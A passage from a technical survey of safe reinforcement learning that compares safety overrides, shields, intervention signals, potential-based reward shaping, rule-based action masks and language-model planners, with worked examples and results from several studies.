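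On a pendulum, the best PPO learner reached an average interval of about 0.09 seconds, while DQN, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, reached 0.397 seconds. Haroon and colleagues explain that large but rare penalties are easier to learn from if the algorithm can reuse old experience. Hamilton and colleagues used much smaller penalties and found that PPO did better, so reward design probably matters more than whether an algorithm is on-policy.

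They then removed the override and its penalty from training. DQN's average interval fell in all three tasks:

| Task | With override and penalty | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Cart and pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Drone in two dimensions | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

The cart and the drone also strayed much further from their targets. Because this test removed both parts together, it cannot show which of them had helped. In a separate comparison that helps to answer this, Haroon and colleagues kept the danger test but replaced the override with an adjustable penalty. With DQN, the penalty worked less well than the override. The intervals were 21% to 52% shorter, and the drone broke its safety limit on up to 35% of steps.

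SAC did not need the override in the same way. On a more complex drone in three dimensions, the average interval was 0.302 seconds with the override and about 0.31 seconds without it, although the drone tilted roughly twice as much without it. An adjustable penalty gave similar intervals and no violations.

A learner that rarely triggers the override in one set of tests, or performs well with it off, may still need it under other conditions. The cart-and-pole learner triggered the override on 0.04% of steps under normal conditions, but on 13.9% when Haroon and colleagues reduced the mass by 30%.

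### Ending the interventions during training

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSERL, which trains real robot arms on tasks such as inserting a plug or opening a drawer, using one recorded demonstration as a guide. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the relevant part of the recorded path, a motion planner brings it back. If the gripper gets stuck near the object, the planner moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The training data include the steps taken during these interventions. The interventions stop as soon as the learner can manage without them.

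The interventions stop after the first successful episode with fewer than ten of them. Liu and colleagues tested this rule on the drawer task by leaving the interventions on throughout training. Performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. They attribute the decline to the learner relying on the corrections, and to false alarms when the robot moved so slowly that the system classed it as stuck.

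The learner also did worse when the interventions ended too soon. With a limit of 50 interventions instead of ten, AutoSERL could stop intervening after a success that had relied on more of them. This evidence comes from a single task, and AutoSERL intervenes to guide the robot as well as to protect it. Ending the interventions also removes the recovery mechanism while the robot is still exploring.

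With all interventions off, the trained policies succeeded in all 50 trials on each of the six tasks. An earlier method, given 20 demonstrations and the same training time, succeeded in 0 to 20. On the plug task, the learner found a path of 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration.

### Learning only from having been stopped

A human supervisor with an emergency stop gives the learner less information than a planner does, because stopping the robot does not show what it should have done. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies learners that receive a reward of −1 when a supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise. With this reward, a robot that never left the start of the paper's small grid would earn the highest possible total, 0.

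They describe a policy by d(s, a), the share of its time that it spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. If φ(s, a) now stands for the probability that the supervisor intervenes, the policy's intervention rate is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

summed over all states and actions. The possible values of d form a many-sided solid, and the policies with the lowest intervention rate form one of its faces, edges or corners. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the learner departs from the best policy, only that policy remains. If the supervisor objects to just one bad action, a large face remains, and many of the policies on it are useless.

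Pronovost and colleagues used a simulated lunar lander and a supervisor who intervened only if the lander descended too fast near the ground. A learner trained only to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground and never landed.

Their own method, RIFT, starts from an earlier policy π₀ that already knows something about the task, for example from imitating people. At each step, it gives the learner

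−φ(s, a) − ω · D(π, π₀)

where D measures how far the new policy π departs from the old one in that state, and ω sets how much this matters. The old policy supplies information about the task that the interventions lack, as a reward for agreeing with a planner could. With RIFT, the lander learned to land.

RIFT also did better than avoidance alone in two walking tasks and when interventions came late. Its advantage was largest when interventions carried little information and the earlier policy was good. All the supervisors were simulated. Pronovost and colleagues also tested RIFT starting from a policy that had learned only from interventions. That policy succeeded almost half the time, and RIFT barely improved it.

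## Rewarding the learner for following advice

Instead of overriding the learner, a planner or rule set can recommend an action and leave the decision to the learner. If the learner chooses to step into the pit anyway, nothing prevents it, so the advice can only work by changing what the learner does. There are three common ways to bring it in:

- A *matching bonus* adds reward whenever the learner takes the recommended action.
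- A *progress bonus* adds reward when the agent completes a step of the plan, whichever actions it used.
- A *tilt* makes recommended actions more likely during exploration and leaves the reward alone.

The two bonuses can change which policy earns the most. The tilt changes only the experience that the learner collects.

### How large the bonus has to be

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a shortcut or by a safe detour. The goal pays 10, and each step costs c. The shortcut takes three steps, but 10% of the time it ends in an accident and the agent never gets the 10. The detour takes 15 steps and never fails. Without discounting, the two routes are worth

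shortcut: 0.9 × 10 − 3c

detour: 10 − 15c

| Cost per step | Shortcut | Detour | Detour with a bonus of 0.5 | Bonus needed to favour the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 9.0 | More than 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 7.5 | More than 1.4 |

A bonus of 0.5 makes the detour the better choice when the penalty is 0.1 per step but is too small when the penalty is 0.2, although the shortcut is equally dangerous. The bonus must also be larger when accidents are rarer. If the shortcut failed only 5% of the time, it would be worth 9.2 with a penalty of 0.1 per step, and the bonus would have to exceed 0.7. A designer therefore needs to know roughly what each route is worth before choosing the bonus.

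### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

Now suppose the designer gives the agent the 0.5 bonus every time it enters the detour. The agent can then step in and out repeatedly. Each round takes two steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, so the net reward is 0.3. Thirty rounds yield as much reward as finishing the detour with a single bonus, and without a time limit, the agent may never finish.

No other bonus size would solve the problem. At 0.1 per step, the bonus would have to be above 0.2 to favour the detour and below 0.2 to give the loop a negative net reward. At 0.2 per step, it would have to be above 1.4 and below 0.4.

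Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), trained a simulated bicycle rider. They rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Bonuses written by language models can have the same fault. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the term "reward flooding" for cases where the agent collects bonuses without completing the task. This and misreading the task's programming interface were the two common faults in their tests. In a grid task with lava, PPO succeeded in 64.4% of episodes without bonuses and in 38.2% with bonuses that a language model wrote in one attempt. Results varied widely between training runs.

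To detect flooding, Wang and colleagues look for a high average reward (above 0.5) combined with a success rate below 20%. When they find it, they report it to the language model and ask it to revise the bonuses. In DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, success was 97.6% with the revised bonuses, compared with 2.3% without any bonus. In the lava task, revision raised success only to 54.4%, still lower than with no bonus.

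### Paying once for each step of a plan

A designer can close the loop by paying for each planned step only once. Ye, Arenz and Kersting (2025), in *Learning from Less*, do this with Dylan, a *differentiable* symbolic planner, which means that training can adjust how much weight it gives to each rule. A language model drafted the rules, such as "a door opens only with a key of the same colour", and people checked them. Dylan selects the plan with the highest estimated chance of reaching the goal. The learner then receives a bonus for each planned step it completes in the right order:

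bonus = max(λ − steps taken / steps allowed, 0)

With λ = 1, a planned step completed halfway through the allowed time earns a bonus of 0.5. Repeating the step earns nothing, because the next bonus is for the next step of the plan. The bonuses can still change which route is best, as the single bonus of 0.5 did for the detour.

A second version adds a reward at every step, which is higher when Dylan's candidate plans look more likely to succeed. If this reward were positive, the agent could collect more reward by prolonging the episode, so Ye and colleagues subtract a constant to keep it negative. But a penalty per step can favour dangerous actions when an accident ends the episode. In the shortcut example, doubling the penalty widened the shortcut's lead from 0.2 to 1.4.

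Ye and colleagues tested Dylan on versions of DoorKey with two possible routes. On a 16-by-16 grid, PPO learned the task only with Dylan's bonuses. On an 8-by-8 grid, the agent learned slightly faster with a bonus at every step than with one-time bonuses. Each result comes from three training runs.

They also report that Dylan reached the goal while avoiding a trap in 98.2% of runs, compared with 42% for PPO. But in that test Dylan controlled the agent itself by choosing among ready-made skills, and PPO had trained only to reach the goal. The result is therefore evidence for planning, but little evidence about advice bonuses.

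### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses never change the best policy. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is usually higher nearer the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. Without discounting (γ = 1), the extra reward is the change in potential. If the potential is 0.5 inside the entrance to the detour and 0 outside, the agent earns 0.5 for stepping in and loses 0.5 for stepping out. The agent now earns no net bonus from the loop and still loses 0.2 in step penalties.

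Over a whole episode, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving only the end state's potential minus the start state's. Müller and Kudenko (2026) note in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that end states must have a potential of 0 if episodes have a finite length. Every route from the same start then receives the same total shaping reward. If the place where the two routes divide has a potential of 2, the shortcut's value falls from 8.7 to 6.7 and the detour's from 8.5 to 6.5, so the shortcut is still ahead by 0.2.

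The proof for discounted rewards starts from the equation for the best possible Q-values:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + F(s, s′) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the same equation with the extra reward F added, and its solution is the old Q-values minus Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. Klassen adds that the Q-values of any policy shift in the same way, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

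The abstract of *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* states that the potential form is also necessary, because any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the world. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless.

The guarantee holds even when the best policy is unsafe. As long as the shortcut is worth 8.7 and the detour 8.5, no potential can make the detour better, however strongly the planner favours it. The designer would have to change the task's own reward, for example by adding a penalty for accidents. That penalty would have to exceed 2 if the task deducts 0.1 per step, and 14 if it deducts 0.2.

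### A head start that can also slow learning

Potential-based shaping can speed up learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that it has the same effect on Q-learning as adding Φ(s) to the starting Q-values. Given the same experience, a learner with shaping and a learner with those starting values make the same corrections, and under most common rules for choosing actions they are equally likely to take each action next. The planner's knowledge therefore serves as an initial estimate that the learner can correct through experience.

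A learner whose starting values were a perfect guess would have little left to learn, but a poor guess can slow learning badly. Wiewiora points out that when the starting values are too low, the time needed to find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing for profitable cycles and reporting the stability of learning separately from whether the best policy stays the same. Experiments in *RECREG* (2026) show why stability needs its own test. *RECREG* added two shaping schemes, both inspired by potentials, to learners with safety conditions. One scheme made one learner settle on a suboptimal policy and another collapse into the safest behaviour, which earned no reward. The other scheme, designed around cycles, helped both learners.

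### Potentials from language and vision models

Because a wrong potential leaves the best policy unchanged, designers can use an unreliable source of advice. Müller and Kudenko give a small vision-language model pairs of images from the task and ask it which is closer to the goal. They train a network on the answers and map its output to a potential between 0 and 0.9. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so the agent gains at least 0.1 even after the previous state's potential is subtracted. In simulated robot-arm tasks, this sped up learning even though some of the model's answers were wrong.

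*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* shapes the agent's reward with a language model's score, from 0 to 1, for how close the agent is to completing its current subgoal. The paper proves that this shaping cannot change the best policy, and checks the result in a world with three states. The best policy stayed the same under all four potentials tested, including one about 20 times as large as the task's reward.

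The proof has a gap when the subgoal changes. In the published algorithm, the extra reward for a step compares both states with the old subgoal, but the next step starts from the score for the new one. Suppose that picking up the key raises the score for "get the key" from 0 to 1, and that the score for the next subgoal, "open the door", starts at 0. The agent has earned 1 and never has to pay it back. If it dropped the key and a new plan told it to fetch the key again, it could earn the 1 a second time. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would close this gap:

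γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

where g is the old subgoal and g′ the new one. The three-state check could not reveal the problem, because it gave each state a single potential.

There is no evidence yet that this method speeds up learning. Scoring every step would have taken weeks on the available computer, so the trial on DoorKey ran with the shaping turned off and tested only the planner's subgoals. The agent succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, against 28.1% for plain PPO, but with three short training runs each, this difference could be due to chance. The agent also never got past its first subgoal, because the language model wrote subgoals, such as "Turn left to face east again", that the program checking for completion did not recognise.

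### Tilting exploration towards the rules

Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, leave the reward alone and change how the learner samples its actions during training. If the rules recommend an action, they multiply its probability by

1 + λε

and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. Here λ is the designer's trust in the rules, and ε shrinks to 0 as training goes on.

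If the robot beside the pit has a 25% chance of making each move and a rule recommends "up", setting λ and ε to 1 raises the chance of "up" to 40% and lowers the chance of each other move to 20%. The robot would still step into the pit one time in five. Once the tilt toward the recommended move has faded, only the task's reward determines which policy is best, and in the earlier example the best policy is to take the shortcut.

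Murari and colleagues deliberately tested imperfect rules, which they took from easier tasks and reused unchanged. They applied rules for a DoorKey grid with one key to grids with four. On the largest four-key grid, only the tilted learner came close to the best possible return. They also tested a rival method that used the rules to set rewards, with a small bonus for matching a recommended action, a penalty for departing from it, and further rewards for progress. Its return stayed at zero in the four-key grids. Other bonus sizes might have worked better, but having to find the right size is a drawback of using bonuses.

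The tilt was not always the best choice. In an office task, the agent had to deliver coffee and mail, but the rules covered only the coffee. The tilted learner improved fastest at first but levelled off at a return of just over 0.65. A version that instead put the rules into the training objective learned more slowly but reached a higher final return. The same happened in a task where the agent had to visit three rooms and the rules covered all three, so the missing mail rule can't be the whole explanation.

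Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a learner should trust such rules. When their DQN learner explores, a recommended action has weight ρ and any other action has weight 1 − ρ. Beside the pit, ρ = 0.8 would give "up" a 57% chance and each other move 14%. On an 8-by-8 DoorKey grid with four keys, the learner did worse when ρ was 0.5 or lower, because it made poor use of the rules, and when ρ was close to 1, because it followed them even where they did not fit the harder task. At ρ = 0.8, it earned more than twice the return of plain DQN on grids with several keys and took at most 5% more computing time.

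Their method also multiplies the Q-values, by a larger factor for recommended actions. This works when Q-values are positive, as the rewards in these tasks suggest they are. In a task with penalties, it could have the opposite effect. If two actions both have a Q-value of −1, and the factor is 1.8 for the recommended action and 1.2 for the other, the values become −1.8 and −1.2, and the learner picks the action the rules did not recommend.

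Both sets of experiments measured return but did not count unsafe steps, even though stepping on a decoration in Veronese and colleagues' office environment ends the episode in failure. The results are evidence that imperfect rules can speed up learning, but not that they prevent accidents during training.

### Adding a shield

den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Potential*, combine potential-based shaping with a shield. A planner uses the shield's model to count how many steps each state is from the goal along a safe path, and sets

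Φ(s) = c × (distance from the start − distance from s)

where c is a positive number. In their example, a car must not leave a car park until the gate is open. At the start, the car is three steps from its goal in the model. Pressing the button that opens the gate brings it to two, so the learner receives a reward of about c for a step that would otherwise earn nothing.

In the shortcut example, the shield would block the shortcut, leaving the detour as the best remaining route and lowering the return by 0.2. The potential would then help the learner find its way through the 15 steps.

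den Hengst and colleagues tested the method on a simulated bank adviser with 38 possible conversational moves and rules from a real regulatory document. With the shield alone, the learner never learned to complete the task, and its accuracy was 0. With the shield and the potential, it was about as accurate as a learner without a shield. But every learner without a shield broke the rules, including those that received the potential-based reward.

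They conclude that symbolic reasoning is necessary for safety during and after learning. Their experiments support this for the methods they compared, but they did not test a learner that was penalized directly for breaking the rules. In the bank task, the shield kept the learner from breaking the rules, and the potential made it possible to learn the task under those rules.

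## Override, advice and built-in knowledge compared

A designer with a good set of rules can enforce them, reward the learner for following them, or train the learner's network to reproduce them. Results from separate papers rarely show which works best, because the tasks, rules and learners all differ. A few studies allow a better comparison by keeping the task and the learner fixed and changing how they apply the knowledge.

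### One rule set in three places

In *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026) wrote rules for when certain actions are legal. A robot arm, for example, may close its gripper only if the gripper is open, empty and in position at the block. They applied the same rules in three ways:

- The *verifier* works only after training. It cancels illegal actions. If the learner proposes none of the actions that the rules cover and exactly one of them is legal, the verifier carries that one out.
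- The *enforcer* also works during training. The learner decides only where to move, and the rule set triggers every other action as soon as it is legal.
- In the *taught* version, an extra part of the network learns to reproduce the rules. After training, the network chooses every action itself.

All three approaches were tested in a MiniGrid maze, where the agent has to open a box, take the key inside, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a ball in the next room. The agent sees only a small area in front of it and receives a reward only at the end. Every version used PPO with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states and trained for 10 million steps.

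| Version | Success | Spread across runs |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 88.8% | ±6.1 |
| Verifier | 90.0% | ±8.4 |
| Enforcer | 98.2% | ±0.3 |
| Taught | 93.8% | ±7.3 |

Only the enforcer's gain clearly exceeds the variation between runs. The verifier's gain of 1.2 percentage points is far smaller than that variation, and the taught version's gain of 5 points is also within it. The published scores imply that successful episodes took about 40 steps in every version, so the versions differed mainly in how often the agent finished.

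In a second task, a robot arm had to pick up a block and hold it at a target. The learner without rules succeeded about 97% of the time, and no version did noticeably better. But the enforced and taught versions reached that level after about 100,000 steps instead of 250,000, which Oswald and colleagues summarize as about twice as fast. The verifier could not speed up learning because it is added after training.

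A third task, taxi trips on a New York street map, had no version without rules because the learner only steered and could not pick up or drop off passengers. The verifier completed 70.8% of unfamiliar trips, the enforcer 68.4% and the taught version 64.0%, although the taught version had six times as much training. The enforcer's lead in the maze did not carry over to this steering-only task.

The verifier and the enforcer guarantee legal actions because they check the rules against the current state before the agent acts. The taught version has only a learned copy of the rules, and nothing checks its output. If the copy is wrong in some state, the agent can take an illegal action there. The guarantee covers only the actions in the rule set and requires correct rules and accurate information about the state.

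The rules complete part of the task as well as blocking illegal actions, so the gains are not purely a safety effect. With the enforcer, the agent only has to walk to the right places, and the rule set takes the key and opens the door. Oswald and colleagues did not test a version that blocked illegal actions without triggering legal ones, which would show how much of the 9.4-point gain came from blocking and how much from triggering. Illegal actions also do little harm in this maze, since trying to pick up a key that isn't there just wastes a step.

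### Enforcing rules only after training

Adding rules to a finished policy did no harm in the maze, but it did a lot of harm in an earlier study of ships. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) turned the international collision rules for ships into a test that removes every non-compliant action before the learner chooses. If a collision becomes likely, an emergency controller takes over.

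They trained three kinds of learner, with ten runs each. All three lost reward for colliding. The second and third also received a "rule reward", which in practice is a penalty based on the other ship's distance, direction and speed. Only the third trained with the rules enforced. The table gives results for artificial encounters between two ships on a collision course:

| Training | Rules enforced in the test | Reached the goal | Collided | Rule violations per episode |
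|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | No | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Collision penalty | Yes | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule reward added | No | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Rule reward added | Yes | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule reward and enforcement | Yes | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the learner trained under enforcement, and training under it nearly doubled the goal-reaching rate. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that enforcing the rules only after training puts a ship in situations it rarely met in training. Late enforcement may have been harmless in the maze because the rules there move the task forward, whereas the rules at sea force detours. In 49 less critical encounters at sea, based on recorded traffic, late enforcement lowered the goal-reaching rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

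The third and fifth rows show the effect of adding enforcement to the same rewards. Enforcement eliminated collisions and rule violations, but the goal-reaching rate fell by about 4 points. The rule reward alone reduced collisions only from 3.13% to 2.85%. This is weak evidence against advice in general, because the reward used a separate formula that only approximates the enforced rules, and Krasowski and Althoff tested it at one strength. They also did not test the third learner with enforcement off, so how much it depends on enforcement is unknown.

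### Forbidding or discouraging an action

Syed (2026), in *The Mechanism Matters*, used the same facts, such as "a key opens a door", in three ways. An *action mask* removed actions that the facts ruled out, as a pre-shield does. Potential-based shaping rewarded progress, such as holding the key. The third method gave the learner extra inputs. PPO trained for 120,000 steps on a 5-by-5 DoorKey grid, with thirty runs per method.

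Without the facts, 21 of 30 runs solved the task, compared with 26 with the mask and 29 with shaping. Syed also measured the area under the learning curve, which is larger when a learner succeeds earlier. It was 0.39 without the facts, 0.69 with the mask and 0.65 with shaping. The extra inputs hardly helped (0.43), since they repeated what the agent could already see. Shuffling the facts reduced the mask's score to 0.34 and shaping's to 0.45, so most of the gain came from the facts' content.

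The mask outperformed shaping on three harder tasks with keys and doors, by 0.37 to 0.18, 0.36 to 0.14 and 0.21 to 0.18. But the two methods gave the learner different information. The mask depended on whether an action could work on the object in front of the agent, while shaping rewarded the stages of the task in order.

A smaller experiment removes this difference. A *soft mask* used the same test as the ordinary "hard" one but made the rejected actions less likely instead of impossible. Three facts mattered for the task, and Syed varied how many of them the mask contained:

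| Correct facts included | Solve rate, hard mask | Solve rate, soft mask |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 89% |
| 2 | 45% | 67% |
| 1 | 30% | 47% |
| 0 | 0% | 10% |

Forbidding actions with a hard mask worked better than discouraging them with a soft mask when the knowledge was complete. When facts were missing, the soft mask worked better; the hard mask could block an action the agent needed, such as picking up the key. Each figure comes from ten runs and one strength of soft mask, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

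The choice of learner mattered too. When Syed replaced PPO with table-based Q-learning, the mask still helped, raising the solve rate from 37% to 51%. Shaping reduced the solve rate to almost zero at every strength tested, compared with 53% without shaping in the same set of runs. The proof that shaping preserves the best policy does not strictly apply here, because the potential depended on what the agent could see rather than the full state.

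None of these results measures safety. One of Syed's other tasks contained lava, but it was a control because it had no keys or doors. As expected, all the methods did about equally well on it.

### Learning from a penalty instead

An override can also be compared with a penalty for the harm itself. Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, wrote rules for five games, such as "do not move up if a car is directly above". In one version, the rules replaced only the random actions that a learner takes to explore. In the other, they replaced any unsafe action during training. The table shows the highest reward that each DQN learner reached in 25,000 episodes:

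| Game | No rules | Rules for exploration | Rules for all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 |
| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 |

Applying the rules only to exploration produced most of the gain, except in Freeway. Nikonova and colleagues report deaths and collisions only relative to a learner without rules. Deaths and collisions fell in all five games, but less in some, such as Ms. Pac-Man, probably because the rules look only one step ahead. When no action is safe, the method picks one at random.

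Nikonova and colleagues compared rules with a penalty only in Crossroad, a game about crossing a road with seven cars. Reaching the other side earned 1 point, and one learner also lost a point for each collision. This penalized learner earned no more than the learners with rules, or even a plain learner with neither rules nor a penalty. But this test compared only rewards, not collisions, and included only one size of penalty. In the main Crossroad test, where every learner lost a point for colliding, adding the rules raised the highest reward from −0.8 to 1.0, so rules plus a penalty worked better than a penalty alone.

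A penalty can discourage an action even where the robot needs it. On the small grid, "right" is fatal beside the pit but necessary in the top row. A neural network uses the same parameters for both places, so an update that makes "right" less likely beside the pit can also make it less likely in the top row, which the robot may not have reached yet.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove a limit on this effect. They call an action *invalid* if it cannot work in a state or would be catastrophic there. If there are n actions, all equally likely at first, the probability of action a in an unvisited state s* after T updates is at most

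π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

where K is the total suppression from those T updates. With four actions and K = 3, the probability of "right" in the top row would have fallen from 25% to at most 1.2%. The proof assumes that a is always worse than some valid action in the states visited so far, and that the network represents s* and those states in similar ways. It covers policy-gradient methods such as PPO, so it doesn't directly explain the result for DQN in Crossroad.

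A mask prevents this suppression because the learner never tries the invalid action. But the learner also gets no practice recognizing when an action is invalid, and it fails when the mask is removed. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict which actions were valid while the true mask was still in place. After training, masking with these predictions scored 43.2, compared with 43.9 for the true mask. This method enforces the rules during training but relies on a learned copy of them afterwards, so it no longer guarantees valid actions because a prediction can be wrong.

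### Intervention and reward guidance in one system

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, combine an override with a form of advice for changing lanes on a simulated highway. The component that takes over is a "teacher", a neural policy trained on a simpler road, and not a planner or rule set. The system has three parts:

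1. **Adaptive intervention.** When the car gets too close to another vehicle, a safety cost rises. If it exceeds a threshold, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. The threshold rises as interventions become rarer, which gives the learner more freedom.
2. **Reward guidance.** Training adds β log π_T(a | s) to the value of each action, where π_T(a | s) is the probability that the teacher would choose it. With β = 0.1, an action that the teacher would choose half the time loses 0.07, and one that it would choose 1% of the time loses 0.46. β increases when the learner exceeds its safety limit and decreases when it drives safely.
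3. **Weighting.** Training gives less weight to a teacher's action if the learner would be unlikely to choose it.

Huang and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and then in combination. These are the results in medium traffic:

| Version | Reward | Safety cost | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 47.34 | 0.11 | 1% |
| Fixed instead of adaptive intervention | 46.99 | 0.28 | 6% |
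| No reward guidance | 47.23 | 0.19 | 2% |
| No weighting | 47.04 | 0.14 | 5% |
| Fixed intervention, no reward guidance | 41.76 | 0.44 | 21% |
| Fixed intervention, no reward guidance or weighting | 37.30 | 0.75 | 39% |

Reward guidance mattered much more when the intervention was fixed. Removing it raised the crash rate by 15 percentage points in the version with fixed intervention, but by only one point in the complete system. The parts partly compensate for one another, so no single row shows the value of advice alone.

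The table also cannot show how much the override helps, because every version has one; even "fixed" intervention lets the teacher take over. The teacher was a useful guide but not an expert. Driving alone, it crashed in 1% of episodes and earned a reward of only 30.37. The learner eventually matched that crash rate and far exceeded that reward.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies holds the planner and trigger fixed while varying only whether the learner can reject the planner's action. Syed's hard and soft masks come close, but they concern task knowledge and are not triggered by danger.

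Such an experiment could use two robots on the small grid, each with its own learner. Whenever a robot is beside the pit and its learner proposes "right", the same trigger calls the same planner, which recommends "up". Both learners receive the recommendation, and the same bonus if they then choose "up". One robot goes up whatever its learner chooses, while the other carries out its learner's choice, even if that is still "right". The experiment would need to test several bonus sizes, since no single size suits every task.

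During training, an exact trigger and planner would keep the first robot out of the pit, but the second could still fall in. Counting each robot's unsafe steps and the goals it reached, with the planner on and then off, would also show how much it had come to depend on the planner.

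## Language models as planner or as learner

Someone has to write the world model or rules that a symbolic planner uses, but a language model can suggest an action in situations that nobody wrote rules for. Designers use this ability in two ways. In one, a small trained policy acts most of the time, and a language model serves as a slow planner when the policy has difficulty. In the other, the language model is the learned part, and fixed rules check its decisions.

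A symbolic planner checks its route against a world model, but a language model's answer comes with no proof that it is safe, so any safety guarantee has to come from a separate check.

### Asking when the learner is unsure

Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, added a language model to a finished PPO learner in Frozen Lake. Their system, ASK, measures the learner's uncertainty with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a neural network. At each step, ASK runs the network 100 times with about a fifth of its units off and averages the action probabilities. If p̄(a) is the average probability of action a, the total uncertainty is

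U = −Σ p̄(a) log p̄(a)

Suppose half the runs give "up" a 90% chance and "right" 10%, and the other half give the reverse. The average is 50% for each move, so U is 0.69, of which 0.37 comes from disagreement between the runs (the epistemic part). ASK treats this the same as a case where every run gives each move 50%, in which U is also 0.69 but none of it comes from disagreement.

When U reaches a threshold, ASK sends the language model the robot's position, the goal, the cells up to two steps away in each direction and the learner's proposed move. If the model's answer is one of the four possible moves, it replaces the learner's move. ASK prompts the model for a safe move but does not check that the answer is safe.

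ASK didn't help on maps of the sizes used in training. The learner alone reached the goal in 93%, 86% and 79% of episodes on 6-by-6, 7-by-7 and 8-by-8 maps. Monteiro and colleagues tried seven language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and none raised these figures by more than one percentage point. Most almost never changed the learner's move. A model with 3 billion parameters changed it more often on the largest maps, and success there fell to 71%.

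The learners trained on 8-by-8 maps failed almost completely on smaller ones, and here the largest language models made a big difference. The table shows the share of episodes that reached the goal:

| Map | Learner alone | With 1.5 billion parameters | With 3 to 14 billion | With 32 billion | With 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 0% | 37% | 0–7% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 by 5 | 1% | 23% | 0–1% | 87% | 86% |
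| 6 by 6 | 0% | 11% | 0–1% | 69% | 75% |
| 7 by 7 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 58% | 68% |

These results are weak evidence for consulting the language model selectively, because ASK consulted it on every step of the transfer tests. Monteiro and colleagues credit the combination of language model and learned policy, since language models acting alone scored close to zero on test maps of the original sizes. But they published no results for the language models alone on the transfer task.

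The two smaller models also failed in different ways. Neither reached the goal often, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters was far more dangerous. With the 7-billion-parameter model, every episode lasted exactly 61 steps, so the robot probably wandered until time ran out. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, episodes on the 7-by-7 maps averaged only eight steps, so few can have run out of time and at least three-quarters must have ended in a hole.

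A follow-up, *ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), tested tasks in which the agent sees only its surroundings. With the original prompt, the language model still almost never changed the learner's action. The new version, ASK+, adds a map of what the agent has seen, the places it has visited and its past actions. In FourRooms, a 19-by-19 grid where the agent sees a 7-by-7 area, success rose from 53% for the learner alone to 70% with ASK+. The language model changed the action on only about 2% of steps. In DoorKey, success rose from 89% to 93%, a difference of four episodes in 100.

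A language model with 2 billion parameters did about as well in ASK+ as one with 4 billion, so the extra context mattered more than model size. In FourRooms, the larger model was almost as successful as ASK+ when it chose every action itself, so the main advantage of ASK+ there was that it called the language model far less often.

### Checking a plan and sticking to it

*When in Doubt, Plan It Out* describes PACT, which asks a language model for a whole route instead of a single move. The language model has 2 billion parameters, and the PPO learner no longer trains. An episode runs as follows:

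1. The learner acts while the language model works on a plan in the background.
2. The language model proposes one move at a time, and a hand-written program predicts where each move leads.
3. A check simulates the finished plan and rejects it if it enters a hole, leaves the grid or misses the goal. The language model then tries to correct it.
4. If the learner becomes unsure before a plan is ready, the robot waits. If the wait takes too long, the learner acts anyway.
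5. Once a plan passes, the robot follows it. If the robot slips off the route, the language model guides it back to a point further along.

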